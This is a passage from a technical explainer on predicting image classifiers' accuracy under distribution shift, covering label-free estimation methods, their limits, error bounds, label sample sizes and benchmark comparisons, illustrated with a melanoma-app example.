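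Only the two new accuracies are unknown. Three networks form three pairs, which is enough to solve for all three accuracies. With more networks, a computer finds the values that best fit all the equations.

The table compares the two lines for some of the shifts Baek and colleagues tested. The last two columns are average prediction errors in percentage points.

| New data | Slope for accuracy | Slope for agreement | R² for agreement | Error, agreement on the line | Error, thresholded confidence |
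|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 0.952 | 0.954 | 0.995 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.946 | 0.972 | 0.993 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.768 | 0.839 | 0.996 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| Wildlife photographs | 0.700 | 0.411 | 0.424 | 5.0 | 12.1 |
| Camelyon17 tissue patches | 0.373 | 0.381 | 0.226 | 5.5 | 11.9 |

The great advantage of this method is that it can show, without labels, when its prediction is unreliable. In the last two rows, both the agreement rates and the accuracies are far from a straight line. A company would see the low R² and know not to rely on the prediction. Thresholded confidence was off by about 12 points in both cases and gives no such warning.

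The warning can fail, however. Baek and colleagues claim errors of 2 per cent or less wherever agreement follows a line, but their own error for CIFAR-10.2 is almost twice that. The agreement rates there fall almost perfectly on a line, but it differs from the line for accuracy. For a network with a held-out accuracy of 95 per cent, the published slopes and offsets predict 83.5 per cent accuracy from the accuracy line and 87.6 per cent from the agreement line, a difference of about 4 points. Without labels, a company can check whether the agreement rates follow a line, but not whether that line matches the one for accuracy.

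The method also needs several networks, and Baek and colleagues used at least 150 for most shifts. To reduce the computation, they also tried training one network and saving copies of it at intervals. With these copies, the method's error was 2.2 points for CIFAR-10.1, a new test set for CIFAR-10, compared with 1.1 for the large collection of networks. For ImageNet-V2 it was 3.6 points instead of 2.1. A company with one product can probably accept the larger error. The method does not work for other types of model, such as random forests, for which the two lines differ.

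### Learning from altered data sets

Another approach is to measure how far a network's accuracy falls on many data sets and use the results to predict the fall on a new one. Few real data sets have the same classes but different conditions, so Deng and Zheng made their own. They took labelled images from the same source as the training data, cut out the objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photographs. They then applied three of six changes, such as rotating the image or adjusting its brightness, at random strengths. These changes don't affect which class an object belongs to, so the original labels remained valid and they could calculate the network's accuracy on each altered set. They made 3,000 such sets for digits and 1,600 for everyday photographs.

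Next, they measured how far each set's embeddings were from those of the training images, using the Fréchet distance, which compares the average and the spread of two clouds of points. If an embedding were a single number, the formula would be

(μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²,

where μ is the average of a cloud and σ its standard deviation. Accuracy fell steadily with distance. The rank correlation between them was about −0.91, where −1 would mean that a greater distance always went with a lower accuracy. A regression on this distance then predicts accuracy for any unlabelled data set. Deng and Zheng also trained a small neural network that receives the averages and spreads themselves as well as the distance.

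On real data, the simple regression was accurate in some cases and poor in others. It predicted an accuracy of 26.3 per cent on one collection of street-number digits, where the true accuracy was 25.5, but 50.1 per cent on a second collection of digits, where the true accuracy was 64.1. On one collection of photographs, it predicted 79.8 per cent instead of 93.4, while counting confidences above 0.7 gave 93.3.

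Guillory and colleagues found that, contrary to this assumption, the same distance often corresponds to a different drop in accuracy in the real world than among the altered images. Regressions on the Fréchet distance and similar measures could predict accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of artificial damage, but on natural shifts they did worse than average confidence. One likely reason is that a distance measures how far the embeddings have moved but not in which direction. A new camera might move them a long way without pushing any image across the boundary between two classes.

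### The spread of outputs over classes

Methods that average confidence or apply a threshold to it treat each output separately, so they miss a fault that is visible only in the whole set. In fog, a network might classify nearly every vehicle as a truck, with high confidence. A user who knows that the road also carries cars and buses can tell that something is wrong without seeing any true labels.

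One way to detect this is to put the probabilities in a table, with a row for each image and a column for each class, and calculate the table's nuclear norm. The nuclear norm is the sum of the table's singular values, which measure how far the rows extend in each of several independent directions. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* divides the norm by √(n × min(n, k)), for n images and k classes, so that the highest possible score is 1.

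The score is high only if the network is confident and assigns images to many different classes. With 100 images and ten classes, a fully confident network that puts ten images in each class scores 1. If it is fully confident but puts every image in the same class, it scores 0.32. A network that gives every class a probability of 0.1 for every image scores 0.1.

This assumes that the images themselves are spread over many classes. Suppose that 91 of the 100 images belong to one class and one belongs to each of the other nine. A network that labels all of them correctly, with full confidence, scores only 0.59. A low score can therefore mean either that the network wrongly favours one class or that the class is common in the domain.

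Confidence optimal transport compares the outputs with the class frequencies that the user expects. It asks how much probability one would have to move to turn the outputs into fully certain answers with those frequencies, and takes the cheapest way of doing so. Suppose that cars and trucks should be equally common, but a network labels 80 of 100 vehicles trucks and 20 cars, always with a confidence of 0.9. For 30 of the trucks, one would have to move a probability of 0.9 from "truck" to "car". For the other 70 vehicles, moving 0.1 is enough. The estimated error rate is

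(30 × 0.9 + 70 × 0.1) / 100 = 34 per cent,

whereas average confidence would give 10 per cent. If the road really carries four trucks for every car, though, average confidence may be right and the transport estimate far too high.

### The 2025 comparison of confidence and dispersity

*Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* compares 12 such scores, some based on confidence, some on how widely the outputs spread over the classes (dispersity), and some on both. The researchers tested 11 networks, trained on everyday photographs or on pictures of 200 bird species. They used images with up to 19 types of artificial damage at five levels of severity, and images with simulated effects of depth, such as fog that thickens with distance. For each network and series of altered data sets, they fitted a line relating each score to the true accuracy and calculated its R².

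| Score | Based on | Average R² | R² for bird species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | Confidence | 0.863 | 0.772 |
| Difference of confidences | Confidence | 0.865 | 0.745 |
| Thresholded confidence | Confidence | 0.891 | 0.761 |
| Confidence optimal transport | Both | 0.971 | 0.956 |
| Nuclear norm | Both | 0.984 | 0.989 |

The nuclear norm was also the most consistent. On damaged photographs, the R² of thresholded confidence dropped to 0.409 for ConvNeXt, a modern image classifier, while the nuclear norm's R² was still 0.967. Thresholded confidence was slightly better in the series with depth effects, with an average R² of 0.985 compared with 0.975. On the plots, real collections fell close to the nuclear norm's line for damaged images. Sketches and ObjectNet, a collection designed to remove common biases of photographs, strayed from the lines for thresholded confidence and the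 difference of confidences.

These results do not show how many percentage points a prediction would be off by, because a score that is always 20 points too high could still have an R² of 1. For any one network, the difference of confidences is average confidence plus a fixed number, so the two rows in the table are nearly the same, and comparing them does not show whether the subtraction helps. A nuclear norm also has to be converted into an accuracy, since 0.6 does not mean 60 per cent. To convert it, a company has to fit a line to labelled, altered data, as Deng and Zheng did, and assume that the new domain lies on it.

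The researchers also made some classes rarer than others in the damaged photographs. When the rarest class had less than 0.4 times as many images as the most common one, the nuclear norm and confidence optimal transport became less reliable. Average confidence and the difference of confidences still tracked accuracy closely at every level of imbalance. In the melanoma app, where 1 per cent of lesions are melanomas, the ratio is about 0.01, so the best score in the table would be a poor choice there. The researchers suggest adjusting such scores to the expected class frequencies, if someone can estimate them.

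A separate test ranked 45 networks on a single data set, the Camelyon17 tissue patches, where held-out accuracy had been such a poor guide. The rank correlation with true accuracy was 0.77 for the nuclear norm and 0.11 for thresholded confidence, which is hardly better than a random order. A hospital could therefore use the nuclear norm to choose among networks.

All these scores need the full list of probabilities, which some commercial systems do not reveal. They also apply only to classification, and the researchers leave object detection to future work, so a maker of pedestrian detectors cannot use the scores as they stand.

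### Adding a foundation model

All the methods so far rely on the network under test or on networks trained on the same data, which may make the same mistakes. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* that a network's biases grow under distribution shift, so an estimate needs evidence from outside the network. They add a foundation model, which is a large model trained on very broad data. They use CLIP and, in a second series, SigLIP, which both measure how well an image matches a written description. Such a model can classify images without further training by comparing each image with the name of each class.

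CLIP's raw scores for different classes are so similar that its probabilities are almost equal, so they can't be compared directly with those of the network under test. Li and colleagues therefore apply temperature scaling to CLIP, choosing the temperature that brings its probabilities on the target sample as close as possible to the network's. They then average the two models' probabilities for each image, giving more weight to the more confident model. Finally, they multiply the network's probability for each class by the averaged probability and add up the products to score how well the network's output fits the combined answer.

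Suppose the network gives a vehicle a probability of 0.9 for "bus" and 0.1 for "truck", while CLIP gives 0.3 and 0.7. The weights are 0.9/1.6 = 0.56 for the network and 0.44 for CLIP, so the combined probabilities are about 0.64 for "bus" and 0.36 for "truck". The score is 0.9 × 0.64 + 0.1 × 0.36 = 0.61. If CLIP had given the same probabilities as the network, the score would have been 0.82. As in thresholded confidence, the researchers set a threshold on held-out data so that the share of images scoring below it equals the known error rate. The predicted error rate is the share of the target sample that scores below this threshold.

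They tested the method on 18 groups of shifted data, from digits to satellite images, with several network designs at different stages of training. These are the average errors across all groups, in percentage points:

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Combination with CLIP | 6.5 |
| Confidence optimal transport with a threshold | 6.7 |
| Combination with SigLIP | 7.3 |
| Confidence optimal transport | 7.7 |
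| Thresholded confidence | 8.5 |
| Average confidence | 12.3 |
| Difference of confidences | 12.7 |
| Disagreement of two networks | 14.9 |

The combination with CLIP has only a tiny lead over optimal transport with a threshold, and each method was best in six of the 18 groups. The lead depends entirely on the four groups of small photographs from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Without them, the average error is 6.9 points for the combination and 5.2 for optimal transport. But on the natural shifts of CIFAR-10, the combination was off by 2.1 points and optimal transport by 12.0, so an outside model can help a great deal in the right domain.

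When Li and colleagues replaced CLIP with random probabilities, the average error rose only from 6.5 to 8.1 points, still slightly below that of thresholded confidence. Most of the method's accuracy therefore comes from the threshold and the network's own outputs. The information CLIP provides about the images reduces the error by about 1.6 points. Treating CLIP's answers as the correct labels gave an error of 10.3 points, so CLIP could not replace the labels by itself.

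It is also doubtful that fitting a temperature helps. With CLIP's built-in temperature, the average error was 6.6 points, almost the same as with the fitted one. With SigLIP's, it was 5.7 points, the lowest average in the paper, compared with 7.3 after fitting. Li and colleagues argue that fitting protects against a badly calibrated foundation model.

The paper acknowledges that the method is limited by what the foundation model can recognize, and it leaves open how to choose one. On digits, the combination with CLIP was off by 12.4 points, while average confidence was off by 2.0. A foundation model trained on few close-up photographs of skin lesions may likewise add little to a melanoma classifier's own outputs, and it could distort the estimate if it makes the same mistakes as the classifier.

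A method's published error can also vary greatly between papers. Thresholded confidence was off by 2.9 points on natural shifts of CIFAR-10 in tests by Garg and colleagues, but by 12.7 in tests by Li and colleagues. Li and colleagues included partly trained networks, which may explain part of the difference, since Baek and colleagues had found that thresholded confidence works badly for networks with low accuracy in the new domain. A company cannot tell from the target sample alone whether its network has such low accuracy.

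## What can only labelled data from the domain tell?

No label-free method can predict performance correctly for every change of domain, because images alone do not determine the correct answers. A company that uses such a method relies on an assumption about how the domain has changed, and it needs labels from the new domain to check that assumption.

### Two towns with the same photographs

Suppose a company offers its melanoma app in two towns and collects 1,000 photos in each. The two sets of photos are alike in every respect, so the network flags 100 lesions and clears 900 in both towns. In the first town, 90 of the flagged lesions and 40 of the cleared ones are melanomas. The network has made 10 + 40 = 50 mistakes, so its accuracy is 95 per cent. In the second town, more people carry an inherited risk that does not show in a photograph. Again 90 of the flagged lesions are melanomas,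 but so are 140 of the cleared ones, which makes 150 mistakes and an accuracy of 85 per cent.

In both towns, a label-free method uses the same network, the same labelled test data from the clinic and the same unlabelled photos, so it gives the same estimate. But the network's accuracy is 95 per cent in the first town and 85 per cent in the second. An estimate of 90 per cent is 5 points off in each town, and any other estimate is further off in one of them.

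Collecting more unlabelled photos does not help, because they show the distribution of inputs more precisely but cannot show which labelling mechanism produced the data. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) makes this argument for methods that output a set of possible labels. Adding randomness to the method does not help either, because its results would still have the same distribution in both towns.

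Garg and colleagues proved a general version in 2022. Suppose someone knows everything about the testing domain, including the labels, and knows exactly how often each input occurs in the operating domain. They can work out the accuracy of any classifier in the operating domain if and only if their knowledge and assumptions leave just one possible P(y | x) for that domain.

The proof constructs a classifier whose accuracy depends on which version of P(y | x) is true. Suppose there are two classes, 0 and 1, and two versions of P(y | x), A and B, are still possible. The classifier outputs 0 wherever class 1 is more likely under A than under B, and 1 wherever class 1 is less likely under A. At every input where the versions differ, the classifier is more likely to be wrong under A. Its accuracy is therefore lower under A than under B, although the unlabelled data are the same.

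For a particular network, the differences may cancel out. If the second town had 10 more melanomas than the first among the flagged lesions and 10 more among the cleared ones, the network would make 50 mistakes in both towns. But the company would need labels to know this. The result applies to all the methods based on confidence and agreement, including Garg and colleagues' own thresholded confidence.

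### Assumptions that restore an answer

Under covariate shift, P(y | x) is the same in both domains, so we can estimate it from the old labelled data. This works only if every kind of input in the operating domain also occurs in the testing domain.

Under label shift, one can work out the new class frequencies from the unlabelled data if every class in the new domain occurs in the old data and the network responds differently to different classes. If it flagged 80 per cent of melanomas and 80 per cent of harmless lesions, it would flag 80 per cent of the photos regardless of how many showed melanomas.

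Expectation maximization is a common alternative to the equations used earlier to find the new frequencies for the melanoma app. It starts from the old frequencies, adjusts the network's probabilities to match them, averages the adjusted probabilities to get new frequencies, and repeats until the frequencies settle. Zhang and Batista (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, instead update the frequencies after each example. They report better results than older methods on CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits.

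Assuming covariate shift and assuming label shift can each give a definite answer, but the two answers may differ. Garg and colleagues show this with two overlapping bell curves. The melanoma app is a simpler example if we pretend there are only two kinds of image, those the network flags and those it clears. At the clinic, the network flagged 12.5 per cent of lesions, and 64 per cent of these were melanomas. In the app, it flags 5.75 per cent.

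| Estimate for the app | If the shift is a covariate shift | If the shift is a label shift |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged lesions that are melanomas | 64% | 14% |
| Missed melanomas per 10,000 photos | 215 | 20 |
| Accuracy | 95.8% | 94.9% |

The problem matters to a doctor who wants to know how seriously to take a flag, but a company that cares only about accuracy could ignore it, because accuracy is almost the same in both columns.

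The photos do not show which column is right. *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) states that the type of shift is generally difficult or impossible to identify from unlabelled data. Several changes can also happen at once. For example, Leest and colleagues study a mix of population change and faulty data.

A broader assumption may fit more cases but not determine the answer. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) examines an assumption that covers both covariate and label shift. It requires the ratio of the new to the old joint probability of an input and its label to be the product of a factor that depends only on the input and a factor that depends only on the label. Both columns of the table satisfy this assumption, so it does not rule out either one.

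Amoukou and colleagues assume instead that a single model would do well in both domains. They warn that if no such model exists, no reweighting method can be expected to estimate performance accurately.

Some information about labels can help even when no single image has one. Suppose that the company has two piles of unlabelled photos from the app and knows from medical records that 30 per cent of one pile and 5 per cent of the other are melanomas. The network flags 28.2 per cent of the first pile and 9.7 per cent of the second. If a is the share of melanomas that it flags and b the share of harmless lesions, then

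0.30a + 0.70b = 0.282 and 0.05a + 0.95b = 0.097,

so a is 80 per cent and b is 6 per cent. The company would discover that blurry phone photos had raised the false alarm rate from 5 per cent, which the label-shift calculation could not detect. It must still assume that melanomas look alike in both piles, and that harmless lesions do too. *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* uses such pairs of data sets to train classifiers without assuming a particular type of shift.

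### A lower limit on accuracy

A company may not need an exact figure if it can be fairly sure that accuracy will not fall below some limit. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, calculate such a limit from unlabelled data. They look for a second classifier, called the critic, that agrees with the network on images from the old domain but disagrees with it as often as possible on images from the new one. If the critic's answers were correct, the network would do well in the old domain and badly in the new one. If even the critic they find rarely disagrees with the network on the new images, the network's accuracy probably will not fall far.

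The disagreement discrepancy is the share of new images on which the network and the critic disagree, minus the same share for old images. If the critic always gave the correct answer, these shares would be the network's error rates, and the error rate in the new domain would equal the old error rate plus the discrepancy. Nobody knows the correct answers for the new images, so the method calculates the discrepancy from the critic's answers instead.

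To train a critic, the researchers keep the network's weights fixed and add a new linear layer. This layer takes either the embedding or the raw class scores as its input. On old images, training rewards the critic for giving the same answer as the network, and on new images for giving a different one. The researchers train many critics with different settings and keep the one with the largest discrepancy on images held out from training. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the result is

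error in the new domain ≤ e + (d_O − d_T) + √[(n_T + 4n_O) × ln(1/δ) / (2 × n_T × n_O)].

Here e is the network's error rate on n_T held-out images from the testing domain. The critic disagrees with the network on a share d_T of these images and on a share d_O of n_O images from the operating domain. The square root allows for chance variation in the samples.

Suppose the network gets 8 per cent of the old images wrong, and the critic disagrees with it on 3 per cent of the old images and 20 per cent of the new ones. With 5,000 images from each domain and δ at 0.01, the allowance for chance is 4.8 points. The error rate on the new images is then at most 8 + (20 − 3) + 4.8 = 29.8 per cent, so accuracy is at least 70.2 per cent. The limit is much weaker for small samples. Some data sets in the study had only 68 new images, which makes the allowance for chance at least 18 points.

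The formula holds only if the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as that of the true labels. Rosenfeld and Garg consider this assumption reasonable because nobody chooses the true labels to make the network fail. They point out that if someone did, the network's accuracy would be exactly 0 per cent. They also cite evidence that a simple rule applied to a network's embeddings can often classify images well in a new domain. But they acknowledge that, apart from chance variation, the assumption is equivalent to the bound itself.

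The two-towns argument therefore applies to this method too. The method would produce the same critic and the same limit in both towns. A limit of 80 per cent would hold in both, but a limit of 90 per cent would be wrong in the second. The advantage over an ordinary estimate is that the assumption is explicit and the limit tends to be cautious.

Rosenfeld and Garg compared their limits with ordinary estimates on 11 collections of images. The last column below gives the share of cases in which the network's accuracy was at least as high as the method predicted.

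| Method | Average error (percentage points) | Accuracy at least as high as predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholded confidence | 6.7 | 30.0% |
| Confidence optimal transport | 6.9 | 25.6% |
| Difference of confidences | 10.5 | 16.7% |
| Average confidence | 10.6 | 12.2% |
| Limit, critic on embeddings | 28.1 | 100% |
| Limit, critic on class scores | 15.0 | 98.9% |
| Limit, critic on class scores, no allowance for chance | 8.3 | 75.6% |

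The ordinary estimates were closer on average but usually too high. Thresholded confidence overestimated accuracy in 70 per cent of cases, by 8.4 points on average. A limit 15 points below the true accuracy is safer but may be too loose to act on. A network with 90 per cent accuracy would typically get a limit of about 75 per cent, so a hospital that requires 85 per cent would reject it.

The table leaves out networks from domain-adversarial training, which aims to make old and new images indistinguishable in the embeddings. A critic that cannot distinguish old images from new ones cannot easily agree with the network on the old and disagree on the new, so it finds a small discrepancy even when the network errs often. For these networks, the limits based on class scores held in only 75 per cent of cases.

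### Better critics

Later researchers differ on whether the critics disagree with the network too much or too little. Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, find that they disagree too much where the two domains overlap. If an image could have come from either domain, training pushes the critic both to agree and to disagree with the network. Mishra and Liu therefore train a second classifier to estimate the probability that each image comes from the new domain, and they reward disagreement in proportion to it. They assume that, where the domains overlap, the network's error rate is no higher in the new domain than in the old one.

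With critics trained on class scores, this reduced the average gap between the limit and the true accuracy from 15.3 to 11.9 points. But the share of limits that held fell from 98.9 to 93.4 per cent, although the researchers had set δ so that 99 per cent should hold. The limits that failed were too optimistic by 2.9 points on average, which may be tolerable for a photo app but is hard to defend in a safety case.

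Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, find that the critics disagree with the network too rarely. Researchers cannot train a critic directly on the number of disagreements, because that number changes in jumps, so they use a smooth substitute. Rosenfeld and Garg's substitute compares the critic's score for the network's answer with its average score for the other classes, but the critic disagrees whenever any one of those classes scores higher than the network's answer.

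With more than two classes, this mismatch can make the critic miss disagreements even with unlimited data. For ten classes, the problem affects images that are between 0.56 and 1 times as common in the old domain as in the new one. To reach the largest discrepancy, a critic must disagree with the network on these images, but the critic that does best on the substitute agrees with the network there. The calculated discrepancy is then too small, and the limit may be too optimistic.

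Marchant and colleagues propose a loss that only lowers the probability of the network's answer, without specifying which other answers should become more likely. It yielded the larger discrepancy in almost 80 per cent of 130 combinations of shift and network. The limits also held more often with this loss, but for small δ they still failed more often than the formula allows. Some of these failures may be due to the domain-adversarial networks included in the trials.

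A critic can also warn of a harmful shift without giving a figure. The alarm goes off if a critic can disagree with the model unusually often on new data. In a test on patient records labelled with five levels of heart disease severity, the new loss raised the alarm's AUROC from 0.913 to 0.984 with only 20 new patients.

### How many labels does a test need?

A random sample of labelled images from the operating domain makes all these assumptions about the shift unnecessary. For an accuracy of p and a margin of error of d, with 95 per cent confidence, the required number of labels is about

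n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d².

For an accuracy of 90 per cent and a margin of 2 points, this gives 865 labels. Halving the margin to 1 point takes about four times as many, 3,458. The total number of images in the domain hardly matters, as long as it is much larger than the sample. The labelled images also need to be independent, because 865 consecutive frames from one drive show much the same street and contain far less information than 865 frames from different drives.

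Measuring performance on a rare class requires many more labelled examples. To measure a recall of 80 per cent for melanomas to within 5 points, a company needs about 246 melanomas. If 1 per cent of lesions are melanomas, it would have to label about 24,600 randomly chosen photos to find that many.

A few labels can give as accurate an estimate as a label-free method. The average error of an estimate from n random labels is about 0.8 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true accuracy, and is largest when p is 50 per cent. At most 36 labels are therefore needed to match the 6.7-point average error of thresholded confidence in Rosenfeld and Garg's trials. With about 103 random labels, a standard inequality gives a lower limit on the true accuracy that is 15 points below the measured accuracy. This limit holds with 99 per cent confidence and needs no assumption about the shift.

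Label-free methods are therefore useful in fewer situations than the papers proposing them suggest. They are most useful when even 100 labels are impractical to get, for instance because a diagnosis takes years to confirm, or when a company has to screen hundreds of domains. A company that wants to enter one new country should usually label some images first.

Showing that failures are very rare takes many more labels. If the failure rate is 0.1 per cent, the probability of n independent trials without a failure is 0.999ⁿ, which falls below 5 per cent at n = 2,995. About 3,000 trials without a failure therefore show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is below 0.1 per cent. The required number is roughly 3 divided by the rate, so testing some safety-critical systems, which must have much lower failure rates, takes proportionally more trials.

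A single failure raises the requirement to about 4,740 trials. A good network can also fail such a test by bad luck. One with a true failure rate of 0.05 per cent, half the permitted rate, has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure. A company should therefore plan for more trials than the minimum and decide beforehand how many failures it will accept.

### Choosing which images to label

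Most images in a random sample are ones that the network gets right, and each of them adds little information. Stratified sampling divides the target sample into groups by predicted risk, then draws a separate random sample from each group. The company could form the groups from the network's confidence or from the leaves of an embedding map. If group k contains a share W_k of all images and has a measured error rate of e_k, then

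estimated error rate = Σ W_k × e_k,

and the variance of this estimate is Σ W_k² × e_k(1 − e_k) / n_k, where n_k is the number of labels in group k. The variance is smallest when n_k is proportional to W_k × √(e_k(1 − e_k)), so large groups and groups with uncertain outcomes should get more labels.

Suppose that 80 per cent of the images are in a low-risk group with an error rate of 2 per cent, and the rest are in a high-risk group with an error rate of 42 per cent. The overall error rate is then 10 per cent, and the company needs 865 labels to estimate it from a simple random sample. If the company divides the labels between the groups in proportion to their sizes, it needs 619. With the best division, it needs 427, of which 200 go to the high-risk group.

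Poor risk predictions do not bias the result, because the company still draws at random within each group and knows each group's size. But they can waste labels. If both groups really had an error rate of 10 per cent, the earlier optimal division would need about 1,115 labels instead of 865. A cautious company could start with a proportional division and adjust it after the first few hundred labels.

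Active testing goes further and chooses images one at a time. The tester has a pool of N unlabelled images, can label only M of them, and uses the labels obtained so far to choose the next image (*Active Surrogate Estimators*, 2022). Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues developed the method in *Active Testing* (2021) because research on reducing labelling had focused on training and largely ignored the cost of labelling test data.

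Choosing images on which the network is likely to fail makes it look worse than it is. The estimate needs a correction that gives less weight to images with a high chance of selection. In the simplest case, where each draw picks image i with probability q_i and may pick it again later, the corrected estimate is

estimated error rate = (1/M) × Σ loss_i / (N × q_i).

If the same two groups make up a pool of 1,000 images, and half of the draws come from the 200 high-risk images, each high-risk image has a weight of 0.4 and each low-risk image has a weight of 1.6. Of 100 labelled images, we expect 21 errors among the 50 high-risk ones and 1 among the 50 low-risk ones. The raw error rate is 22 per cent, but the corrected rate is (21 × 0.4 + 1 × 1.6) / 100 = 10 per cent, which matches the error rate of the whole pool.

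If the tester labels each image only once, the weights also have to account for which images are left in the pool. Kossen and colleagues show how to remove the bias while reducing the variance of the estimate.

Confident mistakes are the main danger. An image that the tester is 100 times less likely than average to pick has a weight of 100. If it comes up in a sample of 100 and the network gets it wrong, that one error adds 100 percentage points to the estimated error rate. The estimate is correct on average over many repetitions, but a company runs the test only once. The company should therefore give every image a reasonable chance of selection, however safe it looks.

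Choosing images one at a time can also be slow. Researchers typically assume that labelling is the main cost and ignore the others, according to *Active Surrogate Estimators*. But if each label takes a pathologist a week, waiting for it before choosing the next image could delay a launch by years. Choosing images in batches would be faster but would make less use of the earlier labels.

### Correcting labels made by a model

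Prediction-powered inference uses a model to label many images, then corrects the result with a small number of human labels. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) proves that the method's confidence intervals are valid regardless of the model's accuracy. A more accurate model makes the intervals narrower.

To estimate accuracy, let z be 1 if the network is right about an image and 0 if it is wrong. Let g be a model's guess at z, for example 1 if a second model gives the same output as the network and 0 if it doesn't. The estimate is

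accuracy = (average of g over the unlabelled images) + (average of z − g over the labelled images).

The second term measures how far off the second model's guesses are on average. Suppose this model agrees with the network on 87 per cent of 100,000 unlabelled images. On another 500 images, it agrees with the network on 435, but experts find that the network is right on 450. The second model has underestimated accuracy by 15/500, or 3 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 87 + 3 = 90 per cent.

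The network's own confidence can also serve as g. The method then subtracts the network's average overconfidence, as the difference of confidences does, but measures it on labelled images from the new domain. The result therefore does not depend on the overconfidence having stayed the same.

A poor model can make the estimate less precise than one based on the human labels alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a version that multiplies g by a number λ in both terms of the estimate. For any fixed λ, this version is right on average even if the model is biased. With a suitable λ, its variance is no larger than that of an estimate from the labelled images alone. When there are very many unlabelled images, the best λ reduces the number of labels needed by a share equal to the squared correlation between g and z.

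The table shows how many labels are needed to measure an accuracy of 90 per cent to within 2 percentage points. The better model is wrong about the network's output on 5 per cent of images, and the weaker one on 10 per cent. Both mark correct outputs as wrong four times as often as they mark wrong outputs as correct.

| Method | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| Random sample | 865 |
| Two risk groups, best division | 427 |
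| Better model, λ = 1 | 472 |
| Better model, best λ (0.68) | 361 |
| Weaker model, λ = 1 | 926 |
| Weaker model, best λ (0.48) | 572 |

A model that judges the network's output is worth using only if it helps to tell the network's mistakes from its successes. Being right 90 per cent of the time is not enough, because always guessing that the network is right would also be correct 90 per cent of the time, without adding any information. With λ at 1, the company would need 61 extra labels if it used a model with that accuracy.

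The basic method also requires the labelled and unlabelled images to come from the same domain. If the company used its old labelled images from the clinic, it would correct for the mistakes the model makes there, which may differ from its mistakes on phone photos. Lee and colleagues note that the original paper also covers some shifts between the two sets of data, but handles label shift only when the labels are separate classes. With the extension to label shift, the company wouldn't have to label new images, but it would again have to assume that each class looks the same in both domains.

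## How accurate are the predictions on real changes of domain?

Published results for the same method differ partly because papers test different changes of domain and partly because they score predictions differently. A method can do very well on one measure and fail on another.

### Absolute error and rank correlation

The absolute error is the distance, in percentage points, between the predicted and the true performance of one network in one domain. Rank correlation instead measures whether the predictions put several networks, or several domains, in the right order. For n items it is

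ρ = 1 − 6 × Σ d² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between an item's predicted and true rank. A value of 1 means a perfect order, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means that the order is exactly reversed.

Suppose that two methods predict a classifier's accuracy, in per cent, in four countries.

| Country | True accuracy | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 88 | 97 | 80 |
| France | 81 | 96 | 83 |
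| Italy | 74 | 95 | 70 |
| Poland | 62 | 94 | 66 |

Method A ranks the countries perfectly, with a rank correlation of 1, but its average error is about 19 points. Method B swaps Germany and France, which lowers its rank correlation to 0.8, but its average error is only 4.5 points. If the company will launch only where accuracy is at least 75 per cent, it would launch in all four countries using method A, including two where accuracy is actually below 75 per cent. Using method B, it would make the right decision in all four. If the company has already decided to launch somewhere and only wants to start in the best country, method A correctly ranks Germany first, while method B ranks France first.

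Deciding whether to launch therefore requires an accurate prediction of the network's performance level, while a ranking is enough for choosing a network or deciding which country's images to label first.

Many papers report R² instead, which can mislead. In one case from Yu and colleagues, R² was 0.912 but the rank correlation was only 0.475, because a few very weak networks lay far from the others and made the line seem to fit well. In another case, R² was 0.881 even though the score fell as accuracy rose.

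A high overall rank correlation can also hide mistakes in the order of the top networks, which matters most to a company that wants the single best one. On images with new backgrounds, thresholded confidence had a rank correlation of 0.952 over all the networks. Eight of the ten networks it ranked highest were among the ten best, but the correlation within that group was only 0.455.

Whatever the measure, a study should also report how well the held-out score alone would have predicted performance in the new domain. An average error of 5 points is impressive if performance fell by 20 points, but if it fell by only 3, assuming no change would have been more accurate. For ranking networks, the baseline is their order by held-out score, which is often a good prediction. The held-out score can't rank domains for a single network, because it is the same for every domain, so even a modest correlation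 is an improvement.

### Ten methods on 29 data sets

Yu and colleagues built ODP-Bench because earlier papers had used different networks and a narrow range of data, mostly variants of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The benchmark has 1,444 trained networks and 29 shifted data sets, 27 of images and two of text. The shifts include artificial damage and changes in drawing style, background, camera position, hospital and group of people. For each data set, they applied ten methods to at least 30 networks and compared each method's ranking of the networks with the true ranking. They called a method effective on a data set if its rank correlation was above 0.7.

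The table gives rank correlations for four of the ten methods on nine of the data sets. The last column shows how many of the ten were effective.

| New data | Thresholded confidence | Agreement on the line | Optimal transport with threshold | Nuclear norm | Effective methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, artificial damage | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 9 |
| ImageNet, severe artificial damage | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 4 |
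| Familiar objects, new backgrounds | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 9 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.26 | 5 |
| Satellite images | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 4 |
| Wildlife, other camera traps | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Camelyon17 tissue patches | 0.30 | −0.64 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 2 |
| Photographs of blond men | 0.39 | 0.16 | −0.83 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Chest X-rays of ill women | 0.05 | −0.53 | −0.85 | 0.33 | 1 |

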